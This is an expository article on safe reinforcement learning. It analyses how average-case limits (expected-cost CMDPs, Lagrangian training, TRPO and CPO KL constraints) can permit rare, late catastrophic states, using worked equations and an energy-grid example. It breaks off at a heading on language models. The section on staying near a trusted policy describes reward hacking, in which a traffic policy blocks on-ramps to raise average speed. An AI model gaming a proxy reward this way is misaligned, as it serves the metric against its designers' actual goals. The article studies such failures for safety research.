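# Average-case divergence constraints and rare catastrophic states in reinforcement learning

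## States, visits and distances between policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns from rewards which actions to choose. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the agent earn its reward without causing harm. Researchers often express this requirement as a limit on an average. They may cap the harm the agent causes in an average episode, or cap how far its behaviour departs, averaged over the situations it meets, from that of an older policy that people already trust. Such limits are popular because averages are fairly easy to estimate and optimize. But a low average doesn't rule out catastrophe, since a terrible event that happens rarely and late may add little to it. A few definitions make it possible to work out fairly exactly how much danger can remain when an average is low, and whether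 other kinds of limit do better.

### Decision processes and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a starting state that may be random. It also has a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

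A policy $\pi$ describes how the agent behaves by giving each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in every state $s$. An episode is one run of the process, such as a match of a game or a delivery by a robot. It goes from a starting state to a stopping point, after which the environment resets.

Most of the theory also uses a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which shrinks rewards that come later. A reward at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one at the start. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper on agents that exploit flawed reward functions, write the expected return of a policy as

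$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward function and the expectation runs over everything that can happen when the agent follows $\pi$. The factor $1-\gamma$ only sets the scale: an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1. The infinite sum covers finite episodes too, if one treats the end of an episode as a move into a state where nothing further happens and all rewards are zero.

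### Catastrophic states

A catastrophic state is one whose harm the agent can neither undo nor offset by doing well elsewhere. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use "catastrophe" for irreparable errors. Their example is a self-driving car crash, which even superb driving afterwards does not make up for. They point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that every error can be repaired. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try everything and recover its losses later.

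Modellers usually make a catastrophic state absorbing, which means that the agent never leaves once it is in. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, has a slightly looser version: the agent is absorbed when no sequence of allowed actions can take it back to the starting states. If $\varepsilon_\tau$ is the chance of absorption at step $\tau$, given that the agent is still safe, then the chance of being safe at step $t$ is

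$$\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} (1-\varepsilon_\tau).$$

If the hazard is a constant one in 10,000 per step, the agent has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000. A simulator can stop this risk from accumulating by resetting the agent whenever needed. A real crash can't be reset, so "absorbing within the episode" understates how permanent it is outside a simulator.

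Absorption alone doesn't make a state bad, since the ordinary end of an episode is also absorbing. The harm has to enter the model separately, as a penalty. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026), an agent stands some distance above ruin, an absorbing state with a fixed value of −100. A safe action moves it up by 1. A risky action moves it up by 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise down by 30, an average gain of 5.1. An agent that maximizes only expected discounted reward still plays safe in the 30 states nearest ruin, so maximizing an expectation can produce caution near a catastrophe. In a second environment, where both actions lose ground on average, the optimal agent gambles in the 16 states nearest ruin, even though ruin there has a value of −100,000. It cannot escape ruin in the long run, and discounting gives a later catastrophe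 less weight than an earlier one. The weight of a catastrophe in an expected return thus depends on its penalty, its probability and how far off it is.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define catastrophe by overall performance. An agent's performance is catastrophic when its expected value, by the designer's true preferences, falls below a safety threshold. They set that threshold no higher than the best value an agent could achieve while knowing nothing about its environment or those preferences. This definition suits their question of what happens when a very capable agent pursues a wrong objective. It suits rare disasters less well, because a policy that ends in ruin once in a thousand episodes and does very well in the rest can stay above the threshold. The state-based definition still counts that ruin as a catastrophe, however well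 the other 999 episodes go.

A comparison between policies also depends on the states at which it is made. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Some researchers score an agent by comparing it with a better policy only at the states the agent reaches. An agent already in Hell scores well on this measure because all actions there are equally bad, so it never again does worse than it could. A comparison confined to these later states misses the agent's error, which was entering Hell.

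### Where a policy spends its time

An average over states needs weights, and the usual weights are the shares of time that a policy spends in each state. The discounted visitation distribution of a policy, also known as its occupancy measure, is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

To compute the share of a state-action pair, one multiplies the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and chooses action $a$ at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, sums over all steps, and multiplies the total by $1-\gamma$. Summing these shares over actions gives the state's share, $\mu_\pi(s)$. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to one. Some papers omit this factor, including *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), whose unnormalized visitation frequencies add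 up to 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Expected return is an average over this distribution. To see why, write the reward at step $t$ as a sum over all state-action pairs in which only the pair that actually occurs contributes. Then collect the terms pair by pair instead of step by step:

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

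The derivation does not require $R$ to be a reward. If $R$ is a safety cost, the expected cost is an average over the same distribution. Each state contributes its share of visits times its cost, so if costs lie between 0 and 1, a state with a one-in-a-million share of visits can add at most one millionth to the expected cost.

Discounting gives states visited early in the episode a larger share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example of an engine that is either good or worn. Under the optimal policy, the engine is good 66.7% of the time in the long run, while the discounted share of the good state is 69.0% if the engine starts out good. The difference is small because the engine keeps moving between the two conditions. It can be large for an absorbing state. If the agent enters one at step $T$, that state's share is $(1-\gamma)(\gamma^T + \gamma^{T+1}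 + \cdots) = \gamma^T$, which shrinks exponentially as $T$ increases.

One can also weight every step equally. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an undiscounted state distribution alongside the discounted one, defined as the average number of visits per step as the number of steps $H$ goes to infinity. In this limit, the time at which the agent enters an absorbing state does not matter, because any finite number of steps before entry becomes negligible. In an episode of fixed length $H$, entry at step $T$ leaves about $(H-T)/H$ of the steps for the absorbing state, so its weight falls linearly with $T$. The weight also depends on whether the modeller ends the episode at the catastrophe, which counts one visit, or keeps the agent in the absorbing state, which counts all the remaining steps. The same catastrophe can therefore have quite different weights in two averages that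 are both called expected cost.

### Distances between distributions

The second kind of average needs a measure of how far one policy is from another. A reference policy is the trusted or earlier policy from which one measures, and a divergence is a number that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they come apart. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes $x$, three divergences do most of the work, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the chi-squared divergence and the total variation distance:

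$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)},$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event, so it never exceeds 1. KL and chi-squared depend on the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$. KL is the average of its logarithm under $P$, and chi-squared is the average of $P(x)/Q(x) - 1$ under $P$. For an outcome a thousand times likelier under $P$ than under $Q$, the logarithm is about 6.9 (with natural logarithms, as throughout) and $P(x)/Q(x) - 1$ is 999. This is why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared for keeping an agent away from behaviour that the reference policy hardly ever shows.

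Take a fair coin as $P$ and, as $Q$, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then total variation is 0.4, KL is about 0.51 and chi-squared is about 1.78. Swap the coins and KL drops to about 0.37, so the order matters. Unless a formula shows otherwise, the learned policy comes first and the reference policy second. The three numbers obey fixed inequalities, which *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) collects in one lemma:

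$$2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \;\le\; \log\!\left(1+\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)\right) \;\le\; \chi^2(P\,\|\,Q).$$

A cap on chi-squared also caps KL, which caps total variation. The reverse does not hold in general, because total variation can be small even when the two distributions' probabilities for a rare outcome differ by an enormous ratio.

If $Q$ gives an outcome zero probability and $P$ does not, KL and chi-squared are infinite, however small $P(x)$ is, while total variation barely changes when $P(x)$ is small. $P$ is called absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$ when, in the wording of *On f-Divergences* (2018), there is no event with positive probability under $P$ and zero probability under $Q$. An outcome to which only $P$ gives zero probability does not make either divergence infinite. If the reference policy never reaches a catastrophic state, any finite limit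 on KL or chi-squared between visitation distributions therefore prevents the learned policy from reaching it. If the reference policy reaches it even once in a billion episodes, the learned policy can reach it too, but doing so more often than the reference policy increases the divergence. This second case is the usual one, because neural-network policies typically give every available action at least a small probability.

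The divergence between two policies depends on which distributions are compared. These can be the policies' action probabilities in a single state, perhaps averaged over the states one policy visits, or their visitation distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues show the difference in a simulation of insulin dosing. A learned policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy, which was a small change in action probabilities, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range, which was a large change in the states visited.

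### Five kinds of guarantee

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven ways of writing a safety constraint. In all of them the agent still maximizes expected reward, and only the condition on the policy changes. For catastrophe, it helps to sort such conditions, and a few that lie outside the catalogue, into five kinds:

- An average-case constraint limits a quantity averaged over episodes or over visited states, such as the expected cost in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) or the expected divergence from a reference policy.
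- A CVaR constraint (for conditional value at risk) at level $\alpha$ limits the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes.
- A chance constraint limits the probability that a stated bad event occurs, for instance that the agent enters an unsafe state at any step of an episode.
- A shield blocks or replaces actions that are unsafe according to a model of the environment.
- A worst-state bound is a limit that must hold at every state in a given set, however rarely the agent visits it.

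### A running example

A small example is enough to compare all five. An agent maintains the software of an energy grid, a setting that Marklund and colleagues also use, in episodes of 1,000 steps. In one episode in ten, at step 500, it reaches a critical state where it can take a destructive action. That action leads to an absorbing catastrophic state, where the agent stays for the rest of the episode. The agent can't reach the catastrophic state any other way, and its earlier actions don't affect how often the critical state occurs.

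The reference policy takes the destructive action in the critical state with probability $10^{-8}$, so its probability of reaching the catastrophe in an episode is $q = 0.1 \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-9}$. The learned policy always takes the destructive action in the critical state and has the same action probabilities as the reference policy in every other state, so its probability of reaching the catastrophe in an episode is $p = 0.1$.

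## The case for limiting expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps two accounts, one for reward and one for harm. Besides the reward $r$ it has a cost $c(s,a)$, a number that the designer attaches to harmful states and actions, and a budget $d$. The agent's problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

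where $J_r$ is the same sum with $r$ in place of $c$ and its own discount factor. These are plain totals per episode, without the factor $1-\gamma$. If episodes are finite, $\gamma_c$ can be 1, which means no discounting. A designer can also use several costs, each with its own budget.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argue against subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. Their example is a chemical plant that might explode. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to count an explosion that affects human lives on the same scale. With a penalty, the designer also doesn't know how likely an explosion is under the resulting policy. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general argument for constraints.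 A designer can usually state how much harm is acceptable, but can't work out in advance which penalty will produce that amount. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behavior, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything.

Recent robot experiments support this. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to squat without dropping below a set height. An ordinary algorithm with a safety penalty did about as well as their constrained method when they chose the penalty's weight well. But the right weight varied a lot from task to task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand.

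### How training finds the price of harm

Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so the methods that estimate and improve one also work for the other. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for the formulation's popularity. If reward and cost share a discount factor, then $J_r - \lambda J_c$ is simply the expected return for the reward $r - \lambda c$, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it. The number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. Lagrangian methods learn this price during training. They work with the function

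$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and look for the policy that maximizes it and the price that minimizes it. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and compute their average cost, $\hat J_c$.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary algorithm, using the reward $r - \lambda c$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat J_c - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
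4. Return to the first step.

Suppose the budget is 25, $\eta$ is 0.01 and the average episode costs 40. Then $\lambda$ rises by 0.15, and harmful behaviour is penalised more heavily in the next round. If the average cost later drops to 15, $\lambda$ falls by 0.1. $\lambda$ settles only when the average cost equals the budget, or when the cost is under budget and $\lambda$ has reached zero. The designer chooses the budget and does not have to guess the right value of $\lambda$.

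This approach has good theoretical support. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, prove that the best reward achievable within the budget equals the value from maximizing $L$ over policies and then minimizing over the Lagrange multipliers. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. The result is less surprising when the problem is written in terms of visitation distributions, because reward and cost are both weighted sums over the same distribution, which makes the problem linear. For neural-network policies the equality is approximate, and the error shrinks as the network can represent more policies.

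The method also works in practice, though it reduces reward. Ray and colleagues tested it on Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots steer around hazards and fragile objects. They combined the multiplier with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm. Averaged over 18 environments, the excess of cost over budget was 2.6% of what PPO alone produced, and reward was 24% of what PPO alone earned.

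The main problem during training is that the cost and the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost penalty, oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace this to the multiplier update, which adds up past violations. The multiplier is still high when the policy has already become safe, and it has often fallen too far by the time the policy becomes unsafe again. They damp the oscillations by adding two terms to the update, one for the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. On *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act from camera images, this version met its constraints consistently, while the version without the added terms fluctuated.

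### When expected cost is a probability

All of this would be beside the point if an expectation necessarily hid rare events. It doesn't. Set the cost to 1 at the step when the agent first enters a catastrophic state and to 0 at every other step, with no discounting. An episode's total cost is then 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, so

$$J_c(\pi) = 1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p.$$

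Geibel and Wysotzki prove this for any set of terminal error states. A budget of $\delta$ then limits the probability of catastrophe to at most $\delta$, no matter how late the catastrophe comes or how little time the agent spends in it. In the energy-grid example, the learned policy has an expected cost of 0.1, which exceeds a budget of one in a thousand, while the reference policy's expected cost of $10^{-9}$ is well within it. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) trains its Lagrangian baselines with this kind of terminal cost and a cost discount of 1, so each completed episode has a total cost of either 0 or 1. The baselines update the multiplier using the average of these totals over newly finished episodes.

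A designer who charges for every step spent in a catastrophic state also gets a limit on probability. Wachi and colleagues show this with an argument from Ono and colleagues' 2015 work on robotic space exploration. For a set $B$ of catastrophic states,

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in B \text{ for some } t) \;\le\; \sum_t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t \in B) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of steps in } B].$$

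The inequality holds because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The equality holds because the expected number of visits is the sum of the probabilities of a visit at each step. So if the expected number of visits is at most $\delta$, the probability of at least one visit is also at most $\delta$.

This limit can be far stricter than intended, though it errs on the side of safety. In the grid example, the agent remains in the catastrophic state for about 500 steps, so expected visits are about $500p$, and a budget of $\delta$ on visits limits $p$ to about $\delta/500$. The two limits are equivalent when the budget is zero. *AutoCost* (2023) points out that an expected cost of zero is equivalent to safety at every state the agent visits, since non-negative costs can average zero only if no positive cost ever occurs.

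A cost threshold of zero is hard for a learning algorithm to meet, though. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that Lagrangian methods trained unstably on Safety Gym with a threshold of zero and couldn't reach a reasonable reward. *SafeDreamer* (2023) attributes poor results at low thresholds to errors in the critic, the network that predicts future cost. A small prediction error matters much more when the threshold is near zero than when it is 25.

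### Pooling

Researchers commonly use a much less carefully defined cost. In Safety Gym, any unsafe interaction incurs a cost of 1 by default, and Ray and colleagues combine all the safety requirements into a single constraint. The customary budget is 25 units per episode, and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses it for every baseline except one that requires zero cost by design.

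Suppose a designer adds a catastrophe to such a pool and charges $C$ units for it, once, on entry. If all other harms use up $b$ units per episode on average, the constraint becomes

$$pC + b \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \frac{d-b}{C}.$$

With $C = 1$, $d = 25$ and $b = 24$, the right-hand side is 1, so the agent can cause the catastrophe and knock over 24 vases in every episode while still satisfying the limit. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) describes the general fault that an expected-cost limit treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones.

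Assigning a cost to each step helps somewhat. A catastrophe in the grid example then has a cost of about 500 units, so a budget of 25 limits $p$ to 0.05 even if nothing else adds to the cost, which still allows one catastrophe in every 20 episodes.

A pooled budget can even favour catastrophe if the simulator ends the episode when one occurs, because the policy then avoids the minor costs of the remaining steps. If the critical state came up in every episode, a policy that incurred minor costs of 0.048 per step would accumulate 48 units over 1,000 steps and exceed the budget of 25. If it instead destroyed the grid at step 500 and the episode ended there, it would incur 24 units for minor harms and 1 for the catastrophe, which would meet the budget exactly.

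The remedy for pooled costs is to give the catastrophe its own constraint, with its own budget and multiplier. Designers can choose to do this because the CMDP framework has always allowed it, and Safety Gym already reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element.

### Discounting

Discounting is harder to give up, because it is part of the standard formulation. For instance, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) defines the expected cost of a CMDP as a discounted sum. A catastrophe at step $t$ adds only $\gamma_c^t$ to the total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a catastrophe that is certain to happen at step 500 adds $0.99^{500}$, about 0.0066. The learned policy in the grid example causes this catastrophe in a tenth of episodes, so its expected discounted cost is about 0.00066. That is within a budget of 0.001, which the designer might have meant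 as one catastrophe in a thousand episodes. The policy would cause a hundred times as many.

Some systems discount much more steeply. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) trains one of its safety critics with a cost discount of 0.9 and a safety threshold of 0.05. If failure costs 1, an unavoidable failure 29 steps ahead has a discounted cost of about 0.047, which is below the threshold. That cost rises as the failure gets closer, but by then no action can prevent it.

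There are still technical reasons to discount risk. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the weighted combination of reward and risk is an ordinary reward only if both have the same discount factor. Otherwise, their algorithm may oscillate and never converge. As a compromise, they suggest training with discounted risk but keeping a second, undiscounted estimate to decide whether a policy has become too dangerous. That seems sensible, since the check still uses the actual probability.

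Another option is to tighten the budget. Any catastrophe up to step $T$ is weighted by at least $\gamma_c^T$, so the probability of one is at most $J_c(\pi)/\gamma_c^T$. Paternain and colleagues use this to show that a discounted budget of $\delta\gamma_c^T$ keeps the probability of leaving the safe set by step $T$ below $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.001$, $T = 500$ and $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the budget has to be about 0.0000066. The guarantee stops at step $T$, and the budget is about 150 times stricter than necessary for a catastrophe at the start of an episode.

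Mestres and colleagues, writing in November 2026, build the probability limit into the cost. For steps 0 to $T$, they charge

$$c(s_t) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\delta}{T+1} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is unsafe,} \\[2mm] -\dfrac{\delta}{T+1} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is safe,} \end{cases}$$

and require the expected total to be at most zero. In effect, the agent receives a small allowance at every step and pays 1 for each unsafe step. Without discounting, the allowances add up to $\delta$, so expected unsafe steps are at most $\delta$, and by the inequality above so is the probability of any unsafe step. Paternain and colleagues had already established this case. With discounting, a policy can collect allowances early, when they count almost fully, and use them late, when an unsafe step is cheap. The probability of ever being unsafe is then at most $\delta + \varepsilon$, where

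$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\delta\, T (1-\gamma_c)}{2\gamma_c^T}.$$

For a fixed horizon, the error shrinks in proportion to $\delta T(1-\gamma_c)$ as the discount factor approaches 1, so longer episodes need a factor closer to 1. For the 1,000 steps of the grid example, a factor of 0.9999 makes $\varepsilon$ at most 5.5% of $\delta$. With a factor of 0.99, even the sharper expression from which this bound is derived permits a total of about $2{,}300\,\delta$, so a target of one in a thousand guarantees nothing. Shrinking the allowance can restore the exact limit, but it makes the constraint more conservative.

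In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues still used a discount factor below 1 because it performed better. They also replaced the sharp step between safe and unsafe with a smooth cost that rises as the robot nears the boundary. The exact constraint on the probability of a safe episode tended to stall learning. They suggest this may be because it gives such a sparse signal.

### Whether a high enough price is a sufficient reply

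A defender of expected cost can answer most of these objections by saying that the designer should price the catastrophe properly. In a pooled budget $d$, holding its probability to $\delta$ requires a price of

$$C = \frac{d}{\delta}.$$

With a budget of 25 and a tolerance $\delta$ of one in a million, a catastrophe should have a cost $C$ of 25 million. If it happens at step 500 and the discount factor is 0.99, the cost has to be about 3.8 billion. The reply is mathematically correct, but it is equivalent to a separate constraint with a cost of 1 and a budget of $\delta$, because dividing both the cost and the budget by $C$ doesn't change which policies comply.

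Raising the penalty for a catastrophe does not make it easier to learn about. Suppose the tolerated probability of catastrophe is one in a million per episode, but the policy's actual probability is one in 10,000. About 90% of batches of 1,000 episodes will contain no catastrophe. After each of these, the estimated cost is zero, the penalty multiplier falls slightly or stays at zero, and the policy update has no example of what to avoid. In the remaining batches, the estimate jumps to at least 1,000 times the budget. The estimates are right on average, but training has to update on one batch at a time. Large penalties can also destabilize training, as happened when Mestres and colleagues raised the safety penalties for ordinary PPO on a drone task.

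The loop can also meet its limit on average while individual policies far exceed it. Suppose the destructive action in the grid example raises an episode's reward by $g$, the limit is $\delta = 0.001$, and each round of training finds the best policy for the current multiplier. The best policy always takes the action in the critical state when the multiplier is below $g$, giving $p = 0.1$, and never takes it when the multiplier is above $g$. The multiplier rises by $0.099\eta$ after a destructive round and falls by $0.001\eta$ after a safe one, so it settles into a cycle of about one destructive round to 99 safe ones. The probability of catastrophe, averaged over rounds, is then the permitted 0.001. Neural networks change more gradually, but Stooke and colleagues confirm that intermediate policies often violate their constraints. Later restraint can make up for wear on a robot's joints, but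 not for the destruction of a grid.

One can instead require every policy used during training to meet the budget. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by testing each policy against many sampled models of the environment. They prove that this keeps expected cost within the budget with high probability. Their proof assumes that prior knowledge supplies at least one policy that is safe under every model they initially consider plausible.

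Without such knowledge, the learner can find out about the catastrophe only by causing it. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes this objection to the risk estimates of Geibel and his co-author, which become accurate only after the agent has repeatedly visited error states such as car collisions and helicopter crashes. An agent can crash any number of times in a simulator, provided its designers knew to include crashes. On a real energy grid, causing even one catastrophe to learn the right penalty is unacceptable.

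## The case for staying close to a trusted policy on average

A limit on expected cost works only if someone has said which states are costly, and the cost estimates become accurate only once training has reached those states. A designer who can manage neither may still have a policy that people trust, such as one that a company already runs or a model of how human experts behave. The agent can then look for improvements on that policy without moving far from it:

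$$\max_\pi J(\pi,\tilde R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \delta.$$

Here $\tilde R$ is a proxy reward, the reward function the designer has. It may differ from the true reward $R$, which expresses what the designer wants. $D$ is an average divergence from the reference policy, and $\delta$ now limits this divergence rather than a probability.

The main attraction of staying close to a trusted policy is that nobody has to list the bad states. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the first version of *Correlated Proxies*, objects that cost constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. One of its test cases is a traffic simulation in which the policy controls autonomous cars and the proxy reward is average speed. The trained policy has cars block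 the on-ramps to a highway, so highway traffic flows freely and the average speed rises while the cars on the ramps stand still. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy does well by the proxy and badly by the true reward. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a limit on departures from human driving counts against this behaviour even if nobody thought to forbid it.

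Reward estimates are also most reliable near the data behind them. A proxy usually tracks the true reward in situations that people considered or collected ratings for, and an agent estimates future reward from states that an earlier policy visited. Errors grow outside that range, and optimization tends to favor behavior whose reward is overestimated. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on human ratings, therefore generally includes a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model.

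### From every state to the average state

The best-known limit of this kind began as a limit at every state. Suppose an agent has run an old policy $\pi$ and is considering a new one, $\pi'$. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected gain from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The return of the new policy is exactly

$$\eta(\pi') = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a),$$

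where $\rho_{\pi'}$ is the new policy's unnormalized visitation frequency. The agent hasn't run the new policy yet, so it doesn't know $\rho_{\pi'}$. Schulman and colleagues substitute the old policy's visits, which gives an estimate $L_\pi(\pi')$ that existing data can supply. The estimate is accurate for small changes and gets worse as the new policy reaches different states. They prove that

$$\eta(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

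where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. An update that raises the right-hand side above $\eta(\pi)$ is certain to raise the true return as well. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ the coefficient is $39{,}600\,\varepsilon$, so a KL of 0.01 in a single state already subtracts $396\,\varepsilon$. An algorithm that respected this penalty would take tiny steps.

Schulman and colleagues therefore drop the penalty and limit the maximum KL to $\delta$. That amounts to one constraint for every state, which they call impractical "due to the large number of constraints". Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the algorithm they propose, limits the mean instead:

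$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big] \le \delta,$$

with $\delta = 0.01$ in their robot experiments. They could run the maximum version only on cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, with a policy that had six parameters. It learned somewhat more slowly than the mean version, and they concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. This is reasonable evidence that the mean is good enough for learning to balance a pole. It reveals little about rare dangerous states, because the measure was total reward averaged over five runs of one easy task.

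TRPO averages KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits, so the constraint doesn't limit what the new policy does in states the old one never reaches. In the grid example, the critical state accounts for one step in 10,000, so a mean KL of 0.01 is compatible with a KL of 100 in that state. The old policy is also only the policy before the latest update, so TRPO doesn't limit how far the agent can move from its initial policy over hundreds of updates.

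RLHF differs in both respects. The reference policy stays fixed, and the average weights each state by how often the learned policy visits it. So a state counts once the learned policy starts visiting it, even if the reference policy never does. But the reference policy's action probabilities there may be a poor guide, since nobody had reason to check them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on the average KL divergence can't replace a limit on the maximum. In their example, the KL is 1 in a context that occurs with probability $p$ and 0 everywhere else. The average is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum remains 1. To address this, they discard a sampled response from training if the KL at any point in it exceeds a threshold. But this only checks contexts that appear in the samples,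 and a very rare one usually won't.

### What an average can guarantee about cost

Replacing the maximum with a mean was at first only a heuristic. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave it a proof and extended it to safety costs. Each update of their algorithm, CPO, maximizes estimated reward subject to two limits. The estimated cost must stay within the budget $d$, and the KL from the previous policy, averaged over that policy's visits, must be at most $\delta$. If the previous policy is available as a choice, the new policy's expected discounted cost satisfies

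$$J_C(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \varepsilon_C = \max_s \Big|\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\Big|,$$

where $A_C$ is the advantage computed for cost instead of reward. So $\varepsilon_C$ is the most that the new policy's choice of action in any one state changes expected future cost.

The proof starts from a bound on the error from using the old policy's state visits. This error is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the mean total variation between the policies' action probabilities. Total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ in each state, and the mean of a square root is at most the square root of the mean. The mean total variation is therefore at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, which gives the formula. The proof doesn't use the maximum KL, so bounding the average KL is enough for a guarantee.

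The guarantee is weak, however. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted excess over the budget is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\varepsilon_C \approx 1{,}400\,\varepsilon_C.$$

Suppose the grid's designer assigns a cost of 1 to entering the catastrophic state and 0 to everything else. Taking the destructive action in the critical state raises expected future cost from almost 0 to 1, so $\varepsilon_C$ is about 1 for the learned policy. The bound then allows the policy's expected cost to exceed the budget by 1,400, although no policy's expected cost can be more than 1. Reducing the allowed excess to 0.001 would require a $\delta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. The bound is informative only when no single action changes expected future cost much, unlike the destructive action here.

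An algorithm can perform well even if its bound is loose, and Achiam and colleagues report that CPO enforced its constraints on simulated robots. But even a tight bound would limit only an expected discounted cost, so it would have the weaknesses of any such limit, including the small weight that discounting gives to a late catastrophe.

### Language models in 2026

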